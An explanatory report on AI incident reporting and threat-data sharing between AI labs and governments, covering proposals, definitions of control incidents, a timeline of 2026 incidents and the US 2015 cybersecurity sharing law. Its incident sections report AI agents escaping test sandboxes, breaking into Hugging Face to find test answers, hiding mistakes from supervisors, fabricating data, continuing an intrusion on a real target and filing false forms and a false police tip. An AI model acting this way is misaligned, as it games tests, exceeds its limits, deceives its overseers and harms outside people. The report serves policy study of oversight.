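# Incident reporting and threat-data sharing between AI labs and governments

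## What AI labs and governments report and share

In AI incident reporting, a company that trains advanced general-purpose models (a lab, or developer) formally notifies a designated body when something has gone wrong with one of them. Threat-data sharing is a looser and more continuous exchange among labs, governments and researchers of information that helps the recipient recognise or stop an attack or misuse, such as the signs that led a lab to spot a criminal group among its customers. Aviation, health care and finance have long had reporting systems, while the arrangements in AI are only a few years old and still changing.

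### What each side knows

A lab knows how it trained a model, how the model behaved in internal tests and what customers ask the model to do. Suppose a state-backed hacking group spreads its work over many accounts, so that each request looks harmless on its own. The lab can compare the accounts, which hardly anyone outside can do, but it often can't tell who the customers really are. An intelligence agency may have followed the same group for years, using surveillance powers that no company has, and still not know that the group has started using an AI model. The lab can close the accounts, but the group may then move to a competitor. The government can also prosecute or sanction the group.

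*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) described governments as having an "inherent information deficit" about AI. Its example was the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation models, the broad models underneath products such as chatbots. Regulators who don't know what companies are building can write rules for the wrong thing. The paper proposed that developers regularly report how they build and deploy their models, what risks and harms they have seen, and what safeguards they use. Officials with the right expertise could then act on the reports. For example, national security experts could propose further tests if they learned that a model had gained a new biological capability.

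### Why a lab may stay silent

Kolt and colleagues gave four reasons why developers might not report incidents. An incident log can reveal commercial secrets to competitors. News of a failure damages a company's reputation, and a written account of it may increase the company's legal exposure. Finally, a lab that reports when its rivals do not takes on these risks alone.

All four stem from a mismatch between who bears the burden of sharing and who benefits. Suppose one lab discovers a phrasing that gets past its model's safeguards and also works on two other companies' models. If the lab shares this, the other companies fix their models and their users are safer. The lab that shared it may get bad press, and it gains nothing unless the others share their own findings later.

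Kolt and colleagues also worried that a lab may run fewer rigorous safety tests if it must hand over the results. That would be worse than withholding results, because even the lab would not know what the tests would have found.

The 2024 paper doesn't establish how much labs withhold, because it argues from incentives and other industries and has no data on labs' behaviour. The companies give a similar account through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or lawsuits, and that unclear law about what they may share makes matters worse. The Forum is well placed to know this, but it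 also has an interest in lighter regulation, so its warning is good evidence that the fears exist and weaker evidence of how much sharing they prevent.

Kolt and colleagues offered several remedies that still turn up in current proposals:

- Only developers that contribute information would receive any, so that nobody could profit from staying out.
- Details of how a company builds its models would go to government alone.
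- Other developers would see some reports without the name of the company concerned.
- Developers might pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.
- A safe harbour, meaning a rule that limits the legal consequences of reporting, would protect those who came forward.

The paper assumed that President Biden's executive order requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations would remain in effect, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

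### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" as if they were one activity. The Frontier Model Forum separates them along four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Giving authorities awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
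| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | Immediately, once someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, as recipients | The company's own teams and the affected parties |

A single event can call for response, reporting and sharing. For example, a lab might discover that extortionists used its model to write the software that locked a hospital's records. Its security staff respond by closing the accounts, preserving the logs and contacting the hospital. Its lawyers report the incident by sending the authority a formal notice within the required period. Its threat analysts share the extortionists' methods with analysts at other labs and update them as those methods change. This sharing would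 be just as useful if no hospital had been harmed yet.

Reporting is usually required by a law, an order or an agreement, though companies can also report voluntarily, whereas sharing depends on trust. The Forum's main warning is therefore that companies will tell other labs less about a problem if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report it to a regulator. The Forum also cautions that deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause will produce premature and unreliable reports, and that collecting reports achieves little if the authority lacks the staff to act on them.

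The Forum wants the law to define reportable incidents narrowly and to leave most near misses and early warnings to voluntary channels. Narrow definitions suit its members, the companies that would have to file the reports. The proposal still has some merit, because serious incidents are harder to spot among many trivial reports. But officials would learn of many early warnings only when a company chose to share them.

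The Frontier Model Forum runs a voluntary information exchange for its member companies. The agreement they signed in March 2025 covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. According to the Forum, the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and describes no particular case. As of May 2026, the exchange ran between companies, and the Forum was still exploring how to include governments. The exchange has no part in mandatory reporting, according to slides the Forum showed at a US government workshop that month.

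### The basic terms

Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or its security or controls fail. Laws define the term more narrowly, each in a different way. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but stopped short of one.

One example illustrates a hazard, a near miss and an incident. A company tests an agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software with little step-by-step direction, on computers that should have no connection to the internet. An engineer has left a connection open, which is a hazard. If the agent finds the connection and tries to use it, but a second barrier stops the attempt, that is a near miss. If the agent gets through and enters another company's server, that is an incident. People who design reporting systems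 care about hazards and near misses because they can learn much the same from them as from a break-in, with far less harm. Public records have been poor at catching them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

Threat data is information that helps others recognise or stop an attack or misuse. For example, a lab might tell its peers that a cluster of accounts, opened in the same week and paid for in the same unusual way, had been asking for code to disable backup software. Other labs can then search their own customers for the same pattern.

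Much of what labs and governments want to discuss is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. A model that can find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal break in. A report proving that the model has this ability may describe the flaw.

This is why there is interest in non-sensitive versions of reports, from which the sender has removed trade secrets, personal data, classified material and any detail that would help someone do harm. Kolt and colleagues outlined part of this approach, in which an incident report would describe the dangerous use the developer observed but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. In the case of the backup software, the lab would also remove the customers' names and the working code but keep the pattern of accounts.

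### Attacked, misused, or acting on its own

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, begins with two categories of incident. In the first, someone attacks the AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, the development, use or malfunction of the system causes harm. This second category includes deliberate misuse, such as a person using a model to help make a biological weapon, as well as cases where people may not have intended any harm, such as a model encouraging a user's delusions.

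By the autumn, events in which agents exceed their instructions had their own definition, in voluntary guidance from NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US government's term for AI in general since an executive order of September 2026, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes.) The guidance defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight their operator imposed. Its examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised movement of physical machinery.

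The word "uninstructed" separates control incidents from attacks. Suppose an agent reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden a command, obeys it and sends money abroad. The agencies treat this as an attack because the attacker instructed the agent, even though the operator never wanted the payment. If the same agent sends the same money because it has worked out that paying someone is the quickest way to finish its task, the event is a control incident. The two payments look identical to the bank, and the only way to tell them apart is to read the agent's logs, so a company may well have to report an event before it knows which kind it was.

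One event can also belong to two categories. The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instruction therefore causes both. The victim may file an ordinary hacking report without knowing that an AI agent was responsible, while the developer may know exactly what its agent did but not whose network it entered.

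A control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define it, does not have to harm outsiders. Kolt and colleagues defined a near miss as a harm that did not materialise. If an agent escaped from its test environment and its operators stopped it before it did any damage, the escape would be a near miss under Kolt and colleagues' definition, but NIST, NSA and CISA would call it a control incident because the agent got past a limit. Two companies could report the same facts under different names, so a count of "incidents" across them would mean little.

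NIST's report on the May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants, covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST's future work includes updating its guidelines for cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, deployers and users.

### The main bodies

Five organisations recur in what follows.

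- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps protect US networks and critical infrastructure. In May 2026 CISA (2026) also issued guidance on adopting AI agents, together with the National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.
- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, assesses the safety of AI models within the Commerce Department. Until recently its name was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.
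- The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI, as reported in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.
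- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models under the AI Act.
- The Frontier Model Forum runs the labs' own exchange.

### Traceability and coercion

Traceability is the ability to follow an event back to the model, developer, account or decision that produced it. Without it, a report can show little more than that something went wrong. A traceable report can show other labs, for example, that a manager approved a release after the model had failed a particular test, so they can check whether they have done the same. But it also identifies the manager and the company. A prosecutor can use it, and so can an official who wants the company to give way on an unrelated matter. Coercion here means using penalties, threats or control over market access to make a company disclose or comply. Some coercion is ordinary law enforcement,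 and Kolt and colleagues favoured sanctions for deliberately false reports, but labs fear that honest reports will be used to coerce them.

How reasonable that fear is depends largely on who receives the report. Kolt and colleagues wanted the government recipients to be independent, secure and technically competent. CAISSI's independence is uncertain. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The center has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.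 Critics quoted in the Associated Press story worry that politics could alter or mute the center's findings in the industry's favour, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. That closeness could also help an administration put pressure on a company, since the president's staff might read a lab's candid account of a failure.

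## Who found the 2026 incidents and who was told

Between April and August 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute acted on real websites, companies and public agencies in ways the models' operators never intended. The incidents ranged in severity from web forms that no official ever acted on to a break-in at a major software platform. Companies, police and reporters have since published enough dates to work out, for most of the incidents, how long the operator took to notice and then to tell anyone.

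### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including a research model that it never meant to release. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they escaped, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them. OpenAI dates the escape to 8 July and the break-in to 11–13 July in its technical report on the breach. The agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

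Hugging Face noticed the incident first, announcing on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to odd activity on the company's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own incident, and that its investigation had turned up an OpenAI address. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

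Accounts differ on who discovered the activity. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first announcement that its security team had discovered it internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relayed a Reuters story whose sources said OpenAI didn't know about the activity until Hugging Face's post. OpenAI's own timeline reconciles most of this. According to the timeline, its staff spotted the agents' activity inside OpenAI three days after the post and connected it with Hugging Face the next day.

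OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked an internal service offline, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service down and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents got out again on 8 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders had not grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered, and some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

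In its announcement and its late July updates, OpenAI mentions contact with Hugging Face, the software's maker, the owners of other affected services and outside reviewers such as the evaluation group METR. It mentions no report to a government agency.

### The wiki and six more cases

Outside researchers exposed another OpenAI case. On 4 September a team led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, which departs from what people intended (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents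 took over a wiki*, 2026).

OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with six more incidents. Agents had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden mistakes from the people supervising them, according to Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. All six incidents happened within the previous six months, while OpenAI was still developing the systems involved, but that range is too wide to calculate how long OpenAI took to disclose each one. OpenAI might have published the six cases anyway, but it promised the framework only after outsiders had written about the wiki.

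### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. The company searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started on Thursday 23 July and by Friday had found three incidents, the earliest dating from April.

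In each incident, Anthropic had told Claude that it was attacking a simulated network with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its findings on 30 July. Neither of those two had noticed the intrusion.

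The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, also had an incident that week. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking challenge. According to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the agents then acted against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Its security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities the same day, according to the legal news service Out-Law. As far as the institute knows, the attempts failed and harmed nobody. One of the models was Anthropic's, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's report of the incident to 4 August.

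### The visa applications and the murder tip

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

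Anthropic notified the State Department on Thursday 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that Anthropic had contacted it about incidents discovered in late September, and declared such notification "not optional".

The false murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. Late on 18 July, the model submitted a tip through the Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone matching the description near the scene. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told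 the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.

The police told the public about the tip before Anthropic did. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried a police statement saying that the company planned to publish a report that Friday, 9 October. The report came out late that day. It also described other unintended behaviour at sites run by federal, state and local agencies, such as exploiting basic software flaws and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic said it had notified every agency involved and had left out names because some of those affected asked it to, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government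 websites* (2026). A State Department official gave Curi and colleagues the number of visa applications.

### How long each step took

The first delay in the table runs from the start of the event to the day the model's operator noticed it. The second runs from that day until the operator told an affected party or an authority. Where only the month is known, the range covers every possible day, and "late September" means 21 to 30 September.

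| Case | Event began | Operator noticed | Operator told others | Public learned | Event to detection | Detection to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 8 days | 1 day |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | April, for the earliest | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85–114 days | 3 days |
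| Hacking challenge (AISI) | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | 4 August | 3 days | Same day |
| First visa application (Anthropic) | May | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 113–152 days | 8–17 days |
| Other 19 visa applications (Anthropic) | August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 21–60 days | 8–17 days |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | By 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |

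Detection took longer than notification in every case, usually much longer. In Philadelphia, detection took 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the phone call or message notifying the police of it.

A reporting deadline would have changed little there. If a law had required Anthropic to tell the police within 24 hours of finding the tip, they would have heard on 29 September instead of 7 October, still 73 days after the model sent it. Such a deadline runs from when the company notices an incident, so it can't shorten the time before that. A legislature could count from when the company *should* have noticed, or require it to monitor its tests, but any time saved would then come from better monitoring. A strict deadline might even lengthen the delay before a company notices if it discouraged labs from looking, as Kolt and colleagues feared reporting duties could.

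The difference between three days and three months is probably due in good part to how closely the operators watched their tests. AISI's security staff saw data leaving the network. Anthropic admitted in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A large data transfer is also easier to spot than one short message typed into a public form, because the transfer sets off alarms and the message looks like ordinary browsing.

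Where a company looks also affects what it finds. Anthropic's July review began five days after the false tip, but it covered hacking tests, and the tip came from a model doing odd jobs on web pages. Most of the visa applications came in August, after Anthropic had published its first findings and while it was building better monitoring for its hacking tests. Later transcript reviews revealed the wider pattern, and Anthropic then switched off some of the models' live web access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

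The eight-day delay for Hugging Face leaves out the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen in May, June and early July, including the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The delay is 11 days if counted from 8 July, when the agents got out. The choice of starting point is a judgement, and the reported dates have also changed. Fortune (2026), writing before OpenAI published its technical report, dated the hack to 9 July.

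A duty to report near misses might have helped here, because someone senior would have had to read the June alert. But staff who saw no reason to stop the test might well have thought a report unnecessary too.

The second delay still matters when an attack is under way or the victim is trying to identify the attacker. Hugging Face spent at least four days, from 16 to 20 July, dealing with an attacker it couldn't identify. If OpenAI had known, a prompt call would have saved Hugging Face some of that work. The visa applications were less urgent by the time Anthropic found them, because the activity had stopped and the department hadn't processed any. Anthropic took longer to notify anyone about the applications than it had after the July break-ins.

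### Who noticed

Anthropic found the three break-ins, the visa applications and the false tip. Hugging Face first found the breach of its systems, though OpenAI found the agents' activity inside its own network. Outside researchers revealed the wiki posts. AISI found the incident in its own tests. OpenAI disclosed the six September cases itself.

Most of the victims could not have reported the incidents themselves. Hugging Face did, but it is a technology company with its own security team, and even it couldn't tell whose agent had attacked it. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July hadn't noticed anything. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their spam folder for 81 days before they learned what it was. A system that relies on complaints from victims would therefore have missed most of these events, and the lab's own records were the only practical way to find them.

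In the published accounts, no government agency brought a lab evidence that the lab's model had misbehaved. The only incident in this group that a government body discovered involved a test that body was running. That might be because agencies weren't looking, or because they couldn't tell a web form submitted by a model from one submitted by a person.

Disclosure by one company helped another find its own cases. Anthropic says it started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and it then took about a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three or four months. News that a competitor's agents had escaped gave Anthropic a reason to search its existing transcripts and a rough idea of what to look for. This is only one example, and Anthropic might eventually have searched them anyway. But it suggests that sharing can shorten the delay between an incident and its discovery,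 which a reporting deadline can't.

### The cases nobody has heard about

An incident gets into a list like this only if somebody notices it and somebody publishes it. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the wiki episode, but the researchers could reconstruct it because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits. Outsiders have no such record of a form submitted to a company's private website.

We therefore can't use these numbers to determine how common incidents are or which lab is safest. Anthropic has more rows in the table than any other lab, but it also searched a great many transcripts and published what it found. A lab that never searched would appear to have no incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search by Anthropic, and also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. The mild incidents,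 such as the visa applications and the tip, and the serious ones, such as the Hugging Face breach, are also little evidence of which kind is more typical. Companies may find mild incidents easier to publish, while serious ones are harder to hide.

The delays may be unrepresentative too. The table leaves out events that nobody has found, which makes the published delays look shorter than the true ones. An event from April 2026 that was still undetected in December, for example, would have a delay of at least seven months. But labs may also catch many minor events within hours and never write about them, which would have the opposite effect. Half a dozen cases aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

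Most of the dates also come from the companies. For example, outsiders can confirm when the tip reached the police website, but only Anthropic knows when one of its employees first read the transcript. Almost every case arose while a company or an institute was developing or testing a model and recording what it did. Readers can learn much less from these cases about agents working for customers, and nothing about criminals or spies who deliberately use a model and try to hide it from the lab.

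## What cybersecurity information sharing achieved

OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to find break-ins it had missed. Network defenders have long tried to make such warnings routine, so that one company's discovery prompts others to check their own systems within minutes. Since December 2015, a US federal law has protected companies that share these warnings, though the protection has two gaps. An automated feed has carried the warnings since 2016, and government auditors have reviewed it repeatedly. The results are mixed, but they come from ten years of practice, while most proposals for AI are still supported only by argument.

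### What companies may share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the federal government. It is called "the 2015 act" here because it has the same initials as the agency CISA.

The U.S. Code (2017), the compilation of federal statutes, defines a cyber threat indicator as information needed to describe or identify an attack or the weakness behind it. This can include how attackers probe a network, the flaw they exploit, the trick that gets an employee to let them in, the channel they use to control a machine remotely, or the harm they did. Examples include the address of a server that sends commands to hijacked computers and the wording of a fraudulent email. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or limits such a threat, such as a filter that blocks the email. The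 definition excludes measures that damage or break into other people's systems without their consent, so a company can't use the act to justify hacking its attacker.

Before sharing threat data, a company must remove any information that isn't directly related to the threat and that it knows identifies a particular person, under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. If a hospital clerk receives a fraudulent email with a stolen patient list attached, the sender's address can stay in the indicator because it is part of the attack, but the patients' names must be removed. The company can check by hand or use software. Privacy was one of the main worries when Congress debated the bill. Recent inspectors' reviews have not found companies or agencies sharing personal data in breach of the act, according to the Congressional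 Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

In return, the sharer gets legal protection. A company isn't liable for sharing an indicator in the way the act allows. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law, and outsiders can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. A company also keeps its legal privilege, the right to keep confidential talks with its lawyers out of court, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains. Regulators can't use an indicator to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity rules.

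These protections cover only the sharing itself. If a bank carelessly loses its customers' data and then shares the attacker's address, the customers can still sue over the loss. Police can also use shared indicators to investigate certain crimes.

The act also gives federal agencies no power to make a company share. According to the U.S. Code, they can't make grants or contracts depend on sharing or withhold indicators from a company because it contributes none. The rule against withholding is the opposite of what Kolt and colleagues proposed for AI, where only developers that contributed would receive anything. Letting companies receive indicators without contributing protects them from pressure but also removes one reason to contribute.

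### How one indicator travels

Suppose a regional bank notices that one of its computers has been contacting an unfamiliar server every ten minutes. Its analysts find that the computer is infected with malicious software controlled from that server. They record the server's address, the type of attack and the time in a standard machine-readable format, and leave out the name of the employee who uses the computer.

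The bank belongs to Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary service that CISA runs. When the bank joined, it signed the terms of use and set up its own server to link its security equipment to CISA's. That server sends the record to CISA. The U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* requires such records to go automatically to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CISA needs the bank's consent before telling other federal bodies who sent the record.

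CISA distributes records through three collections, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which audits the Department of Homeland Security. One goes to federal agencies that have signed a joint agreement. Another is open to every participant, including state governments, companies and foreign partners. The third goes to companies and other non-federal bodies that have signed a separate collaboration agreement with CISA.

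A hospital's server receives the record and passes the address to the hospital's firewall, which blocks it. Security staff can check their logs to see whether any hospital computer has already contacted the address. Nobody at the hospital needs to know about the bank, and the whole process can be automated.

The government also shares indicators with industry. An intelligence agency may learn of a malicious address through a secret operation, and if the address itself isn't classified, it can go into the feed. Only company staff with security clearances can see material that has to stay classified. CISA had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024, up from 1,819 the year before.

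### ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

Much of what defenders want to tell each other doesn't fit into a feed. A hospital may want to know how an intruder got from the billing system to the patient records, and whether victims who paid the ransom got their files back. Many industries share this kind of information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body that collects and redistributes threat data. A member sends an account of an attack to the centre's analysts, who compare it with other members' accounts, add advice and circulate an alert, usually without naming the victim. Members also talk directly, in calls and closed forums.

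An ISAC can save its members some of the work of dealing with government. Companies can exchange indicators among themselves and have a body for their sector submit them to federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies also share threat information with companies through ISACs. An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that nine of 14 agencies did so, according to MSSP Alert. The Department of Homeland Security plans a similar AI-ISAC.

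The sender of a message can control how far it travels with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world use:

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who receive it directly, such as those in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
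| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, such as other security teams in the industry, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The label can change as an incident develops. A water company that is still trying to remove an intruder might describe the attack to three specialists under TLP:RED, because the intruder could react if the information leaked. A week later, the company might let its ISAC send a version to all members under TLP:GREEN. WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, a bulletin about a federal programme for finding and fixing software flaws, has the most open label, TLP:CLEAR.

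No technical control stops a recipient from forwarding a TLP:RED message. The labels work because people who ignore them stop receiving messages. The 2015 act adds some legal force by requiring companies that receive an indicator to comply with any lawful restriction the sender has placed on it.

### What the audits found

DHS OIG has published figures for AIS from its early years to 2024. The table's last column gives the number of indicators and defensive measures participants shared.

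| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

By these numbers, AIS did best in 2020, its busiest year. But DHS OIG (2022), which examined 2019 and 2020, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the finding that quality was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

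The volume then fell by 93% in two years. About four-fifths of the drop came in 2022, when one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 had an equally narrow cause. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its own customers. It supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one, more than 4 million in each. Without it, the 2024 total would have been below 2.3 million. (The totals seem to add the collections together, so an indicator that went into two of them probably counts twice.)

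A single member's decision to leave or join therefore moved the total by eight or nine million each time, so the total is a poor measure of how willing companies are to share. The number of participants is a better measure, and it fell by 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* had reported the same complaint from the previous audit. The 2015 act's legal protections were fully in force during the decline, so although protection from lawsuits may be necessary for sharing, it clearly wasn't enough to keep companies in AIS.

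The auditors asked 135 AIS participants for their views. Only 10 replied, all from the private sector, and they found AIS useful and effective. Companies that had lost interest in AIS were presumably less likely to reply.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, so each item shared cost about $11 in 2023 and just over $1 in 2024. The drop was due mainly to one new member. These figures don't measure how many attacks the feed stopped, because the totals count an out-of-date address the same as one that prevents an attack.

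In July 2025, GAO found that the 2015 act had contributed positively to sharing. The remaining obstacles included reluctance to share, worries about classified data, inconsistent formats and a lack of resources, according to MeriTalk. GAO's positive finding is compatible with the disappointing AIS figures because AIS is only one of the channels the act protects. Companies may have left AIS but kept sharing through ISACs or commercial services, which the AIS figures don't cover.

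GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), published in November, drew on a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the report also cites concern that companies hesitate to share information about AI tools because they are unsure of their liability. These are experts' opinions, and GAO didn't measure how much information companies withheld.

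GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker had set up several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and find versions that got past them. Many indicators describe a particular file or server, so they stop working once the attacker switches to another. If agents make switching easy, feeds of these indicators will go out of date faster, and defenders will need descriptions of the attacker's methods, which change more slowly but are harder to put into a standard format.

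### A law on short extensions

Congress set the 2015 act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, took effect again on 12 November, and lapsed again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. An extension then kept it in force until the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

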